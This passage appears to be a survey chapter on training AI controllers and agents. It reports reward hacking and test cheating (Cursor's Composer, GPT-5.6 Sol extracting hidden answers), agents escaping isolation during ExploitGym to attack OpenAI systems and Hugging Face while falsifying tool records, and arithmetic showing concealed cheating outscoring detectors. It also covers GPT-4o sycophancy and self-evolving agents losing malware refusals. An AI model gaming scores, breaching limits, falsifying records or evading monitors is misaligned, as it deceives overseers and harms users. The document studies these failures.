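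Liu, Lin and colleagues used only retail tasks, and their simulated tools may fail in simpler ways than real ones. Models released after their tests may do better. But their results strongly support testing a controller with tools that return false values, because a test in which tools either work or return an error message would miss the most harmful fault they found.

### How errors spread between agents

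When several LLMs work on a task together, one can build on another's mistake. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) placed one error in the instructions of the first agent in a team and counted how many agents adopted it. In teams where each agent passed its work to the next, the error spread step by step down the chain.

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a pipeline that failed without anyone planting an error. Later agents turned weak evidence from earlier agents into a confident probability forecast without checking whether the evidence had any substance.

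Researchers often classify such failures with MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure types that a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2025. It covers faults in a system's design, misunderstandings between agents, and poor checking of results. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists repeated steps at 15.7%, disobeyed task instructions at 11.8%, incorrect verification at 9.1%, and withheld information at 0.8%. It presents these rates as measurements of its own agents, but at least three exactly match those in the original MAST study, so they probably aren't independent evidence.

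MAST is based on systems whose agents share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (October 2026) extends the classification to agents that each keep their own private information. Such a team can fail because the lead agent never discovers what another agent can do, because the scope of the task changes as the lead passes it on, or because the lead delegates work and then doesn't use the result. These failures could become more common as companies connect controllers to agents that other companies run.

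**Which structure best limits the spread of errors?** *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of structure, model and benchmark, keeping the tools, prompts and total computing budget the same. In a centralised team, a controller assigns the work and reviews the results. In an independent team, the software joins the agents' results together without comparing them. In a decentralised team, the members debate with each other. A hybrid team has a controller, and its members also communicate directly.

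| Structure | Tasks solved | Context omitted | Coordination failures | Trace-level error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 15.8–25.2% | None | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 24.1% | None | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 11.2% | 3.2% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 8.3% | 1.8% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | Not given | 12.4% | 5.1 |

"Context omitted" means that an agent left out information that it needed and that had already come up. Centralised teams did this least. Kim and colleagues report a reduction of 66.8%, but they measure it from the top of the single-agent range. Measured from the bottom, it is still 47%.

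The factors in the last column estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, based on the text that the agents produced. They are not ratios of failure rates. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, which is 1.2 times as many. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* cites 17.2 and 4.4 next to its own theorem about failure rates, so readers could wrongly conclude that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent. The theorem itself rules out such an increase in the main experiments, because it limits the increase in failures to the number of agents, which was at most four.

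A reviewing controller can therefore prevent some errors, even when it is closely related to the models it reviews. This seems to conflict with the position paper's claim that large models hardly correct each other. The explanation may be that comparing an answer with the record helps a reviewer find a missing fact, but not a false belief that both models share.

Preventing these errors didn't raise the average success rate. Centralised teams solved almost the same share of tasks as single agents but took nearly four times as many turns. Results varied widely between kinds of work. On financial analysis, centralised teams solved 63.1% of tasks and single agents 34.9%, because different agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time.

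On a planning benchmark based on the game Minecraft, the result was reversed, with single agents scoring 56.8% and centralised teams 28.2%. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the object. A team gave the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although every agent could already see the inventory, and used much of its budget on messages. Splitting a task makes sense when agents can work on its parts separately, but otherwise each handover risks losing information.

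### Task lengths at 50% and 80% reliability

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures reliability by the length of the tasks that a model can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it timed human experts on a range of tasks, most of them in software, and estimated each model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long human experts take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this was about 50 minutes. The 80% horizon is always shorter because it requires the model to succeed four times out of five.

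According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR has each model attempt each task about eight times, then fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of how long the task takes a human. A model's horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. METR (2026) later re-estimated the horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks, and the results generally fell within the earlier uncertainty ranges.

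METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* plots both the 50% and the 80% horizon for each model. The arithmetic of chained steps gives an idea of how far apart they should be. If the risk of a fatal mistake were the same in every minute of a task, the two would have a fixed ratio:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × ln(0.80) / ln(0.50) ≈ 0.32 × 50% horizon

If the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task, a model with a 50% horizon of 50 minutes would have an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, and it would reach 95% reliability only on tasks shorter than 4 minutes. METR doesn't assume a constant risk when it fits its curve, so its 80% figures can differ from this estimate.

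Horizons have since grown a great deal. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks of that length. Assuming the same constant risk of failure, a 16-hour horizon would mean about 5 hours at 80% reliability and 70 minutes at 95%. An operator who needs an agent to work unattended should therefore plan around tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon.

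Even an 80% horizon doesn't show how consistent a model is, because the curve combines results from many different tasks. A model with an 80% horizon of five hours might fail one attempt in five at every five-hour task, or it might always solve four-fifths of those tasks and never solve the rest.

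## What goes wrong when the score is a poor measure of the task?

A controller that trains on scores learns to do whatever scores well. If the score is a poor measure of the task, training can raise the score while the work gets worse. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in a way that defeats the task's purpose. It doesn't require any intention to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows a well-known example, in which a program playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race.

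### A worked example

Suppose a controller can use two kinds of plan for a task. An honest plan passes the scorer 70% of the time and serves the user 70% of the time. A gaming plan passes the scorer 90% of the time but serves the user only 30% of the time. If the controller chooses the gaming plan with probability g, then

average score = 0.70 + 0.20g

real service = 0.70 − 0.40g

| Share of gaming plans | Average score | Real service |
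|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.30 |

For every point the score gains, service to the user falls by two points. Training moves the agent towards the bottom row at an increasing rate. With the REINFORCE update and step size of 5 from the earlier example, each update raises the gaming plan's logit by 5 × g(1 − g) × 0.20 on average and lowers the honest plan's by the same amount. The first six updates raise the gaming plan's share of choices from 5% to 10%, while service falls by only two points, which an operator could easily mistake for noise. Seven more updates raise the gaming plan's share to 47%, and service drops to 0.51.

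If g is exactly zero, the update is also zero. A flaw in the scorer does no harm if the controller never encounters it.

In most real tasks, nobody measures whether the real goal was met. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides a test environment that measures both the score, which is passing the tests, and the real goal, which is mathematical correctness. Models picked up reward hacking before reinforcement learning began, when as little as 1% of the examples they imitated contained it, and the behaviour resurfaced during reinforcement learning. The small controller in *AOrchestra* imitated 2,000 records of another model's work. One per cent would be 20 records, which a person skimming the data could easily miss.

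### What each score could reward by mistake

The scores in OpenAGI and *ToolOrchestra* are open to different kinds of hacking, most of which are only possibilities so far.

| Score | Behaviour it could reward by mistake | Observed or possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a reference (OpenAGI) | An answer or picture that resembles the reference but gets the important detail wrong | Possible |
| LLM judge (ToolOrchestra) | Text that gets the judge to accept a wrong answer | Observed with other judges, possible here |
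| Cost penalty (ToolOrchestra) | Leaving out a check that would have caught an error | Possible |
| Credit for preferred tools (ToolOrchestra) | Extra calls that do nothing for the task | Possible |
| Users' reactions | Flattery, or avoiding work that might go wrong | Observed in GPT-4o and in Cursor's Composer |

Ge and colleagues score text with BERTScore, which compares the words of an answer with those of a reference by meaning. "The man is wearing a red shirt" and "The man is not wearing a red shirt" share almost all their words, so a false answer might still score well. Their image measure has a similar weakness, since a repaired photograph can resemble the original overall even if the shirt is the wrong colour. For pictures generated from a description, the CLIP score measures how well the picture matches the words, but not whether the picture is good.

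OpenAGI's controller has few ways to exploit these measures because it only chooses and orders about a dozen expert models and can't use any of them twice. A controller that writes its own answers has far more freedom to find wordings that score higher than they should.

**LLM judges.** A controller trained with GPT-5 as its judge, as in *ToolOrchestra*, might learn, for example, to list several names in case GPT-5 accepts one. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes earlier cases in mathematics where LLM judges accepted empty symbols and nonsensical replies as correct.

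An agent can learn to exploit such weaknesses through training alone. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for agents, used its automatic verifier as a reward. On search tasks, the agent learned to put increasingly complex code into its tool calls, which overwhelmed the LLM judge inside the verifier and led it to pass attempts that should have failed. Adding a check on the style of the text stopped this. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also found, on school-level mathematics problems, that LLM judges without special training are easy to exploit.

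Training does not always exploit a judge that has many flaws. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a small DeepSeek model used as a judge accepted bad answers at high rates in fixed tests but was not exploited in training, while a more accurate judge built from it was. The paper's explanation is that training can strengthen a trick only if the model being trained sometimes tries it and the judge rewards it.

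Suppose a controller gives an empty answer once in 1,000 attempts, and the judge always accepts it. The controller also pads wrong answers with confident reasoning 50 times in 1,000, and the judge accepts 40% of those. The empty answers earn one undeserved reward per 1,000 attempts and the padded ones earn 20. Training will probably amplify the padding first, although the empty answer would look like the worse flaw in a test of the judge alone. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* reports that a measure combining how often a model produces a flawed answer with how often the judge accepts it predicted which loophole the model exploited first. Developers should therefore test the judge on the kinds of answer their own controller writes.

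**Costs and tool preferences.** Under *ToolOrchestra*'s cost penalty, a controller can score higher by skipping a check. Models can also stop using tools when tool use isn't penalized. In *ParaVT* (2026), which trains models to use tools on video, tool use fell from 2.5 calls to zero within seven training steps. The paper calls this reward hacking. A penalty for skipping tools brought the calls back, but they remained poorly formatted until the researchers changed the training further.

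Penalising an agent for using resources doesn't have to do harm. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) describes a method called OTC-PO, which penalises tool calls and reduces redundant ones without making answers less accurate. Whether that holds for other tasks depends on how often a call that seems redundant would have caught a mistake.

Credit for preferred tools could cause the opposite problem. *ToolOrchestra* counts every call to a preferred tool, whether or not it was useful. Suppose a user gives local search and success a weight of 1 each, and gives cost and time no weight. Some attempts in a group fail. Of the successful ones, one searches twice, the lowest count in the group, and another searches ten times, the highest. The first gets a reward of 1 and the second gets 2, so the eight extra searches would double the reward even if they were useless.

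### Learning from users' reactions

Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding model Composer on live use. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that the company turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model's weights, tests the new version, and can release it about five hours after the cycle began. They report two cases of reward hacking.

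In the first, Cursor had been discarding any training example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on purpose when a task was likely to fail, because it never received a bad score for them. Training makes low-scoring behaviour less likely but is unaffected by discarded examples, so invalid calls can replace ordinary failures. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples. *ToolOrchestra* also leaves badly formatted calls out of its updates, so its controller could in principle learn to do the same.

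The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right, but this reward never made asking a worse choice than editing. Without a fix, the number of edits would have dropped sharply. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward.

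Jackson and colleagues argue that live training increases the risk of reward hacking but also makes it easier to detect, because real users notice when the work isn't done. In the case of the clarifying questions, however, it was Cursor's monitoring that caught the problem. Jackson and colleagues also report that in a live comparison, the new version's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But the training reward is also based on users' behaviour, so these figures are weak evidence that the code itself got better.

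Users can also like behavior that exploits a flawed score. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked useful alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

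OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout was complete. OpenAI has since said that it will block a release over behaviour problems even when tests with users look good.

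Users can often discover bad code sooner than bad advice, because the code breaks when someone runs it. Someone who gets bad but flattering advice may give it a thumbs-up long before the consequences appear, and may never connect them with the model. A controller that learns from ratings can likewise be rewarded for bad work whenever its users can't check the answer.

### A test that cheating made unreadable

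Reward hacking also makes it hard to find out what a model can do. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

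The model's 50% time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR treats these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which is why that estimate is so uncertain. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

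The wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats, so the tests may be partly at fault. If a developer's software counts a cheating attempt as a success, the developer will overestimate the controller and, in training, teach it to cheat again.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, when agents got around the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, the website that supplied HuggingGPT's expert models. No one had told them to do this. According to OpenAI, the main model involved was for internal research only, and the tests ran without many of the safeguards it uses in its products.

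METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had started looking for a way to cheat because their task was impossible. OpenAI counted 198 of the 898 tasks as never solved by any of its models, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board.

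OpenAI says reward hacking was a main cause of the attack and describes agents trying to look up solutions online. METR concludes more specifically that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, adds that this was the most common reason agents gave in their written reasoning for joining the attack.

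By then, the agents had a general way to produce the expected answers. But they had read about ExploitGym and believed the scorer would also check whether they had found each answer in the intended way. OpenAI's version didn't make that check, so the answers they already had would have passed, and the attack didn't improve their scores.

METR's account has limits. It covers mainly 7 to 13 July, it relies partly on AI agents to analyse more than a thousand very long records, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The agents' written reasoning also may not reveal everything that influenced them. But OpenAI, which had access to much more, also describes agents continuing the attack because of what they believed about the scorer, and the two accounts differ mostly in emphasis.

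The models weren't being trained during the tests, so the agents already had this behaviour when the tests began. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found that complex cheating became more common during the run. Training reinforced the cheating, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in the tests.

### Can cheating spread to other behaviour?

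A bad habit on programming tasks matters more if it spreads beyond them, and Anthropic's *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025) reported that it may. *Emergent misalignment* means that training on something narrow, in this case cheating for a reward, leads to harmful behaviour in other situations.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) builds on that work. A model may connect cheating with being bad, so the paper tests whether it helps to teach the model beforehand that the two don't go together. The researchers trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that present reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They then gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and hints about how to cheat. The documents did not protect the model against emergent misalignment.

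A correct program fails a wrong test, so models in this experiment could score only by cheating. The experiment is therefore useful for studying what happens after a model has learned to cheat, but not for estimating how often ordinary training leads to cheating. Its conditions are still plausible, since ExploitGym also contained impossible tasks, though unintentionally.

### More scorers and hidden tests

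An obvious remedy is to add a second scorer with different weaknesses. In the worked example, suppose the second scorer passes the gaming plan half the time, independently of the first, and passes the honest plan in the same cases as the first. If the reward is the average of the two scores, both plans have an expected reward of 0.70, and training does not favor the honest one. If an attempt is rewarded only when it passes both scorers, the expected reward is 0.45 for the gaming plan and still 0.70 for the honest plan.

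So it matters how a developer combines the scores. GPT-4o's training already used many signals, and adding one more seems to have made things worse by weakening an existing one. The scorers also have to fail in different ways, because if both are copies of the same LLM, the gaming plan will probably still score close to 0.90.

A scorer can also change along with the model. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* studies a system that plays chords to a live melody. Ordinary training tends to make the output of such a system trivial. The researchers trained a second scorer alongside the system to distinguish its playing from real music, and rewarded the system when the scorer classified its playing as real. Its playing became more varied, and feedback from expert musicians supported the result. This approach needs many examples of good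 work, which a controller's developers may not have for unusual tasks.

Hiding the tests from a controller prevents it from writing an answer that fits only those tests, as long as they stay hidden. GPT-5.6 Sol found ways to get at hidden material. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a similar problem in software repair tasks, where some agents downloaded a later version of the software and copied the repair from it.

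Xiaomi's remedy was a "hack agent" that looks for leaks and weaknesses in each task before training. The developers fixed what it found and reran it until it could no longer cheat on any task. This is probably worth doing for any controller with access to the internet or a code interpreter. But it shows only that this one agent found nothing more, and a controller that improves in training may find something the agent missed. OpenAI had also tested the isolation of its agents before July 2026, and the agents still got out through previously unknown flaws.

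### Rewards for steps

Scoring each step should give an agent fewer ways to cheat on the final result, and it helps with credit assignment. *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration with Constrained Data Synthesis* (2026) gives partial credit for valid calls and more for calls made in an order that respects their dependencies.

Every partial reward is also a new score that a controller can exploit. In the same paper, a call can earn credit for running successfully even if it returns data the task didn't need. *MATCH* (2026) describes a related problem with rewards that are simply added together. A controller that calls the wrong tool can still earn credit for filling in arguments correctly. If it should check a refund but cancels the order instead, it gets credit for the right order number. *MATCH* avoids this by giving credit for arguments only when the tool's name is correct.

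*Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) gives a model that works on images credit for using each required tool, plus a bonus when it uses an optional tool and also answers correctly. During training, the researchers saw the model raise its reward in ways that conflicted with efficient problem-solving, and their reward includes a penalty to discourage this. Rewards for individual steps seem most useful when people know which steps a task needs. These rewards may train the controller to copy one approved route when a request is open-ended and several plans could work.

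### Penalties for cheating, and concealment

A developer can also look for cheating and give it a score of zero. In the worked example, the gaming plan scores 0.90 and the honest plan 0.70. If a detector catches a share d of the gaming attempts, the gaming plan scores 0.90 × (1 − d) on average, which is below 0.70 once d exceeds about 22%. A fairly poor detector would therefore be enough if the controller has only one way to cheat.

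Now suppose the agent can cheat in two ways, an open form that the detector catches 50% of the time and a concealed form that it catches only 5% of the time. The open form earns 0.45, the honest plan 0.70 and the concealed form about 0.86, so training favours the concealed form. The share of cheating that the detector catches then falls from 50% to 5%, and the developer may conclude that the penalty worked. A fine of more than 3.1 points for each detected case would make even the concealed form earn less on average than the honest plan, but it would also penalise honest attempts that the detector flags by mistake.

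The Hugging Face incident gives this worry some support. The agents put a lot of effort into altering the records of their own actions because they believed that the scorer would examine how they had found their answers. About 7% of the records that METR examined contained false tool results, all small-scale. Greenblatt reports that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were trying to fool an automatic check that didn't exist, but a person who later relied on those records would also have been misled.

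METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. It also credited OpenAI with not training against the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Penalising suspicious reasoning could teach a model to stop writing it down. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Developers can still monitor an agent's chain of thought, as long as they keep the results out of the reward.

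OpenAI's response to the incident includes more scorers that judge how an agent did a task as well as whether it succeeded. The agents imagined a similar check and tried to fool it, so on its own this might reward better concealment. The scorers also reward an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, which is more promising. When only success counts, an agent gets no reward for honestly reporting that a task is impossible, so even a small chance of cheating successfully gives it a higher expected score.

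The reward for stopping is hard to set. If stopping earned 0.5, cheating would score higher on average only if it succeeded more than half of the time. But a controller with a 40% chance of solving a hard task honestly would also score higher on average by stopping. Scoring therefore requires knowing which tasks are impossible, and METR notes that this isn't always easy to determine for ExploitGym's tasks.

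## What happens to safety when the agent keeps learning?

An agent can become less safe even when its score measures the task well and it never cheats. If the score covers only the quality of the work, learning can weaken behaviour that the score leaves out, such as refusing to write malware. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this *misevolution*, meaning harmful change that arises while an agent improves itself, without an attacker. Ordinary tasks alone can cause it, so removing every harmful example from an agent's experience may not prevent it.

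### What can change after a task

Shao and colleagues describe learning with nearly the same formula as Gao and colleagues' survey. After each task, an update rule may change one or more of the agent's language model, memory, tools and workflow, which is the order of its steps and the way the software combines their results. The rule's designer aims to maximize total utility u over many tasks. Usually u measures performance, and safety counts only if the designer includes it in u. The rule stays fixed in this formula, whereas *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) also covers systems that change their own scoring or their own method of improvement.

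The agents that Shao and colleagues tested got better at their work. The table shows those gains next to one safety result for each agent.

| What changed | Agent | Ordinary tasks solved | Safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter coding model | Maths: 54.0% to 72.6% | Refusals of malware requests: 31.3% to 0.6% |
| Weights | SEAgent, which operates a computer | Code editor: 13.0% to 40.5% | Unsafe completions: 39.5% to 55.3% |
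| Memory | SE-Agent, which repairs software | Software repair: 46.0% to 60.0% | Refusals of malware requests: 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow, which writes programs | Programming: 81.6% to 93.3% | Refusals of malware requests: 36.3% to 5.6% |

SEAgent and SE-Agent are different systems. An operator who tracked only the ordinary tasks would have approved all four changes. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns against this mistake under the heading "Capability Evidence Is Not Safety Evidence".

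### Changes to the weights

Absolute-Zero trains a single model to write coding problems and solve them, and software runs the code to check the answers. Shao and colleagues compared four such models with the Qwen2.5 models they started from. On HarmBench, a set of 400 requests for harmful help, the share of safe answers fell by 4.5 to 7.8 percentage points. It also fell for all four models on two other general safety tests. When the researchers ran the training themselves and tested two models every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

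The self-written problems contained nothing harmful, so Shao and colleagues looked for another cause. They trained the starting model to imitate the correct solutions from one training run. The starting model's share of safe answers fell from 70.5% to 63.5% with the original reinforcement learning and to 52.25% with imitation. They suggest that pressure to perform well on tasks weakens a model's earlier safety training. The experiment used only one model, and it is better evidence that the training method matters than that this explanation is right.

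*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) found a similar difference when it trained models on conversations that biased simulated users had preferred. The models became more dishonest, and training them to imitate the conversations had a larger effect than using a method that learns from preferences. Training a controller to imitate successful attempts, as *AOrchestra* did with its small controller, may therefore be less safe than it looks, though neither study tested a controller.

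SEAgent chooses its own practice tasks, concentrating on what it recently failed. On 140 test cases, its rate of unsafe completions rose after training in most categories, including from 18.2% to 71.4% for phishing websites, but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% for "I'm not a robot" tests. The categories average only about 14 cases, so the result for any one category is uncertain. Shao and colleagues also saw the trained agent carry out instructions that the original version would have refused. In one case, it began adding a horrific picture to an ordinary video to frighten viewers.

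### Memories of harmless work

SE-Agent's weights never changed. It worked on 50 software problems in three rounds and kept a summary of strategies that had succeeded. Shao and colleagues then added those strategies to its prompt and gave it 160 requests for malicious code. It refused less often, and the share of requests it complied with successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Another quarter of its answers were neither refusals nor successes, and probably contained incomplete or faulty code.

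The two tests differed in their instructions as well as the memories. The first prompt told the model only that it was a helpful coding assistant. The second also told it to use the memories to complete the current task, which could have made it less likely to refuse. The longer prompt could also have made its safety training less effective.

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that stored experience only from harmless tasks, on websites or in simulated households, and then received harmful requests. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose in all 21 comparisons, which covered seven models and three safety tests. To test the effect of length separately, the researchers also replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length for five of the models. These are the shares of harmful requests that succeeded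 in one of the web tests.

| Model | No memories | With memories | Extra instructions of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

Extra text alone made little difference, so most of the increase came from what the memories contained. This finding makes the SE-Agent result more believable, but it isn't a replication because Zhao and colleagues used different agents and tests. They also found that GPT-4o became less safe as the software retrieved more memories at a time, even though each memory was harmless.

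Zhao and colleagues then read the cases where memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Many of the memories described an action that is harmless in one place and dangerous in another, such as lighting something in a house. Others described a general routine, such as opening a container and placing an object in it. In 18% to 39% of the household cases, depending on the model, the memories had mainly corrected formatting errors that had previously kept the agent from carrying out the harmful task. A higher success rate on harmful requests can therefore reflect greater competence rather than less willingness to refuse.

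When the agents kept storing experience during use, the harmful success rate rose early and stayed high. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

### Memories of satisfied customers

Shao and colleagues also tested what happens when memories include users' ratings. They wrote 40 cases by hand, covering sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each case, the agent saw how often different actions had satisfied users, read six past conversations, and then answered a new request.

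In one medical case, the user says he has been shot in the chest. The agent's memory lists a 99% success rate for reassurance and a 1% success rate for sending people to an emergency room, because earlier patients were angry about false alarms. Gemini-2.5-Pro told the user to rest, breathe deeply and drink water, and cited the two success rates as justification. Claude Sonnet 4 told a user with the same injury to call an ambulance, and explained that safety had to come before satisfaction scores.

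Across seven models, an average of 71.8% of decisions were unsafe when the agents had memories, compared with none when they didn't. The models differed widely. In one run, the automated judge rated 39 of 40 decisions unsafe for Gemini-2.5-Pro and 14 of 40 for GPT-5. Human judges checked that run and disagreed with the automated judge on at most two cases per model, so judging errors probably aren't the test's main weakness.

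The hand-written memories are a bigger weakness. They overwhelmingly favoured the wrong action, and the prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The experiment shows how agents respond to a badly skewed memory, but not how often real use would produce one.

A second experiment let the memory develop by itself. One copy of Qwen2.5-72B played a customer and another played a service agent for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave the agent ten test questions after every ten rounds. The agent behaved consistently, with no sign of a problem at round 50, until its safety suddenly collapsed at round 60. Between those two tests, it had given a refund for an unreasonable request and received a high rating. From then on, it associated refunds with good ratings and gave unjustified refunds.

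The refund experiment used a single simulated history and few test questions, and the source of its ratings is unclear. The rating prompt in the paper's appendix is for someone buying a drone, and it calls for a high score only if the seller lies about the product. If the refund experiment used a similar prompt, its ratings rewarded bad behavior much more than ordinary customers would. Still, a real customer could easily give top marks for an undeserved refund, and the agent needed only one such rating.

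Memories may also make agents more likely to invent results. Shao and colleagues gave two models 30 tasks that required a tool that didn't work. With about 1,300 plans from earlier tasks as memories, each model made up a result in three more tasks than without them. This difference is too small to be sure of the effect. If it is real, it could add to the false values that agents already pass on when a tool fails.

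### Tools that the agent makes or adopts

An agent can also learn by writing a tool for one task and reusing it later. Shao and colleagues tested this with 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first unpacks an ordinary archive and may save its program as a tool. It then has to unpack an archive that could contain a file with a specially written path, such as one that points to the computer's list of user accounts. If nothing checks the path, unpacking could overwrite that list.

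On average, eight models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the cases. In 34.5% of cases the saved tool was flawed, and in 31% the tool was sound but the agent used it without a necessary check. GPT-4o had the highest rate, 76.0%, so the "over 76%" in the paper's introduction is not the average. There were only 25 cases, so each one changes a model's rate by four percentage points.

More importantly, the experiment didn't compare these agents with agents that write a new program for the second task. New programs might have had the same flaws, so the 65.5% shows that these agents often produce insecure code, but not that reuse makes them less safe. An LLM judged the results here too. People checked its judgments for two of the models, and its agreement with those people was good, at 0.72 and 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement.

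Some of the individual examples are better evidence that reuse adds risk. In two of them, a tool worked as intended on its first task but was unsafe for a later one. One agent wrote a tool that removes names and phone numbers from customer records, then used it on medical records. The result still contained ages, postcodes and hospital departments, which together could identify a patient. Another agent wrote a tool that makes two folders identical. When a user later asked it to update one settings file on a live system, it chose the same tool, which would have deleted the other settings files in the folder.

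Agents can also adopt tools from the internet. The researchers made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, then asked six models to turn each sample into a tool. The best model refused 7.3% of them, and the worst two refused one each. However, the prompt told the models to rely mainly on the project's description and to use the code only for reference. The test therefore shows how models behave when nobody asks them to look for danger, which is probably common, but not how well they can detect malicious code.

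### A workflow that selects the harmful answer

AFlow, the fourth kind of learning agent in the study, searches for a better sequence of steps while the model and its memory stay the same. It started with one call to Qwen2.5-72B. After 20 rounds of improvement on programming problems, the best workflow had the model write three answers independently and choose among them. Refusals of malware requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

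Nothing in this workflow looks dangerous, but simple arithmetic shows how it could cause the change. Suppose each attempt has a 36.3% chance of being a refusal, independently of the others, and the selection step always prefers code to a refusal. The system then refuses only when all three attempts do:

0.363³ ≈ 0.048

This gives 4.8%, close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. The selection step alone could explain nearly all of the loss, even if the model was just as willing to refuse as before. In practice, repeated attempts at the same request tend to have the same outcome, so other changes to the workflow may have contributed.

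The selection step can also make the harm worse when none of the attempts refuses. In one example, the request was for a program that sends spam under the control of a remote server. Two of the answers only simulated contact with the server, while the third connected to it and followed its commands. The selection step chose the third because it matched the description most fully, which would have been a good reason on an ordinary programming task.

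A controller could lose caution in a similar way by choosing among expert models, although these studies didn't test it. Suppose one expert refuses doubtful requests and another carries them out. If the outcome reward counts only completed tasks, the controller would learn to send doubtful requests to the second expert. The system would then refuse less often even though neither expert had changed.

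### Why harmless success can weaken caution

The simplest explanation is that most of these systems score only success. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests and rightly refuses 20 of them. If its memory keeps only completed tasks, it omits those refusals, and every example the agent later retrieves shows it carrying out a request. If the memory also records failures and counts refusals among them, the agent will learn to treat caution as a mistake. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same problem, in which ratings of task performance preserve memories of success whether or not the agent acted safely, and a memory about safety, once the software deletes it, is lost unless a person restores it.

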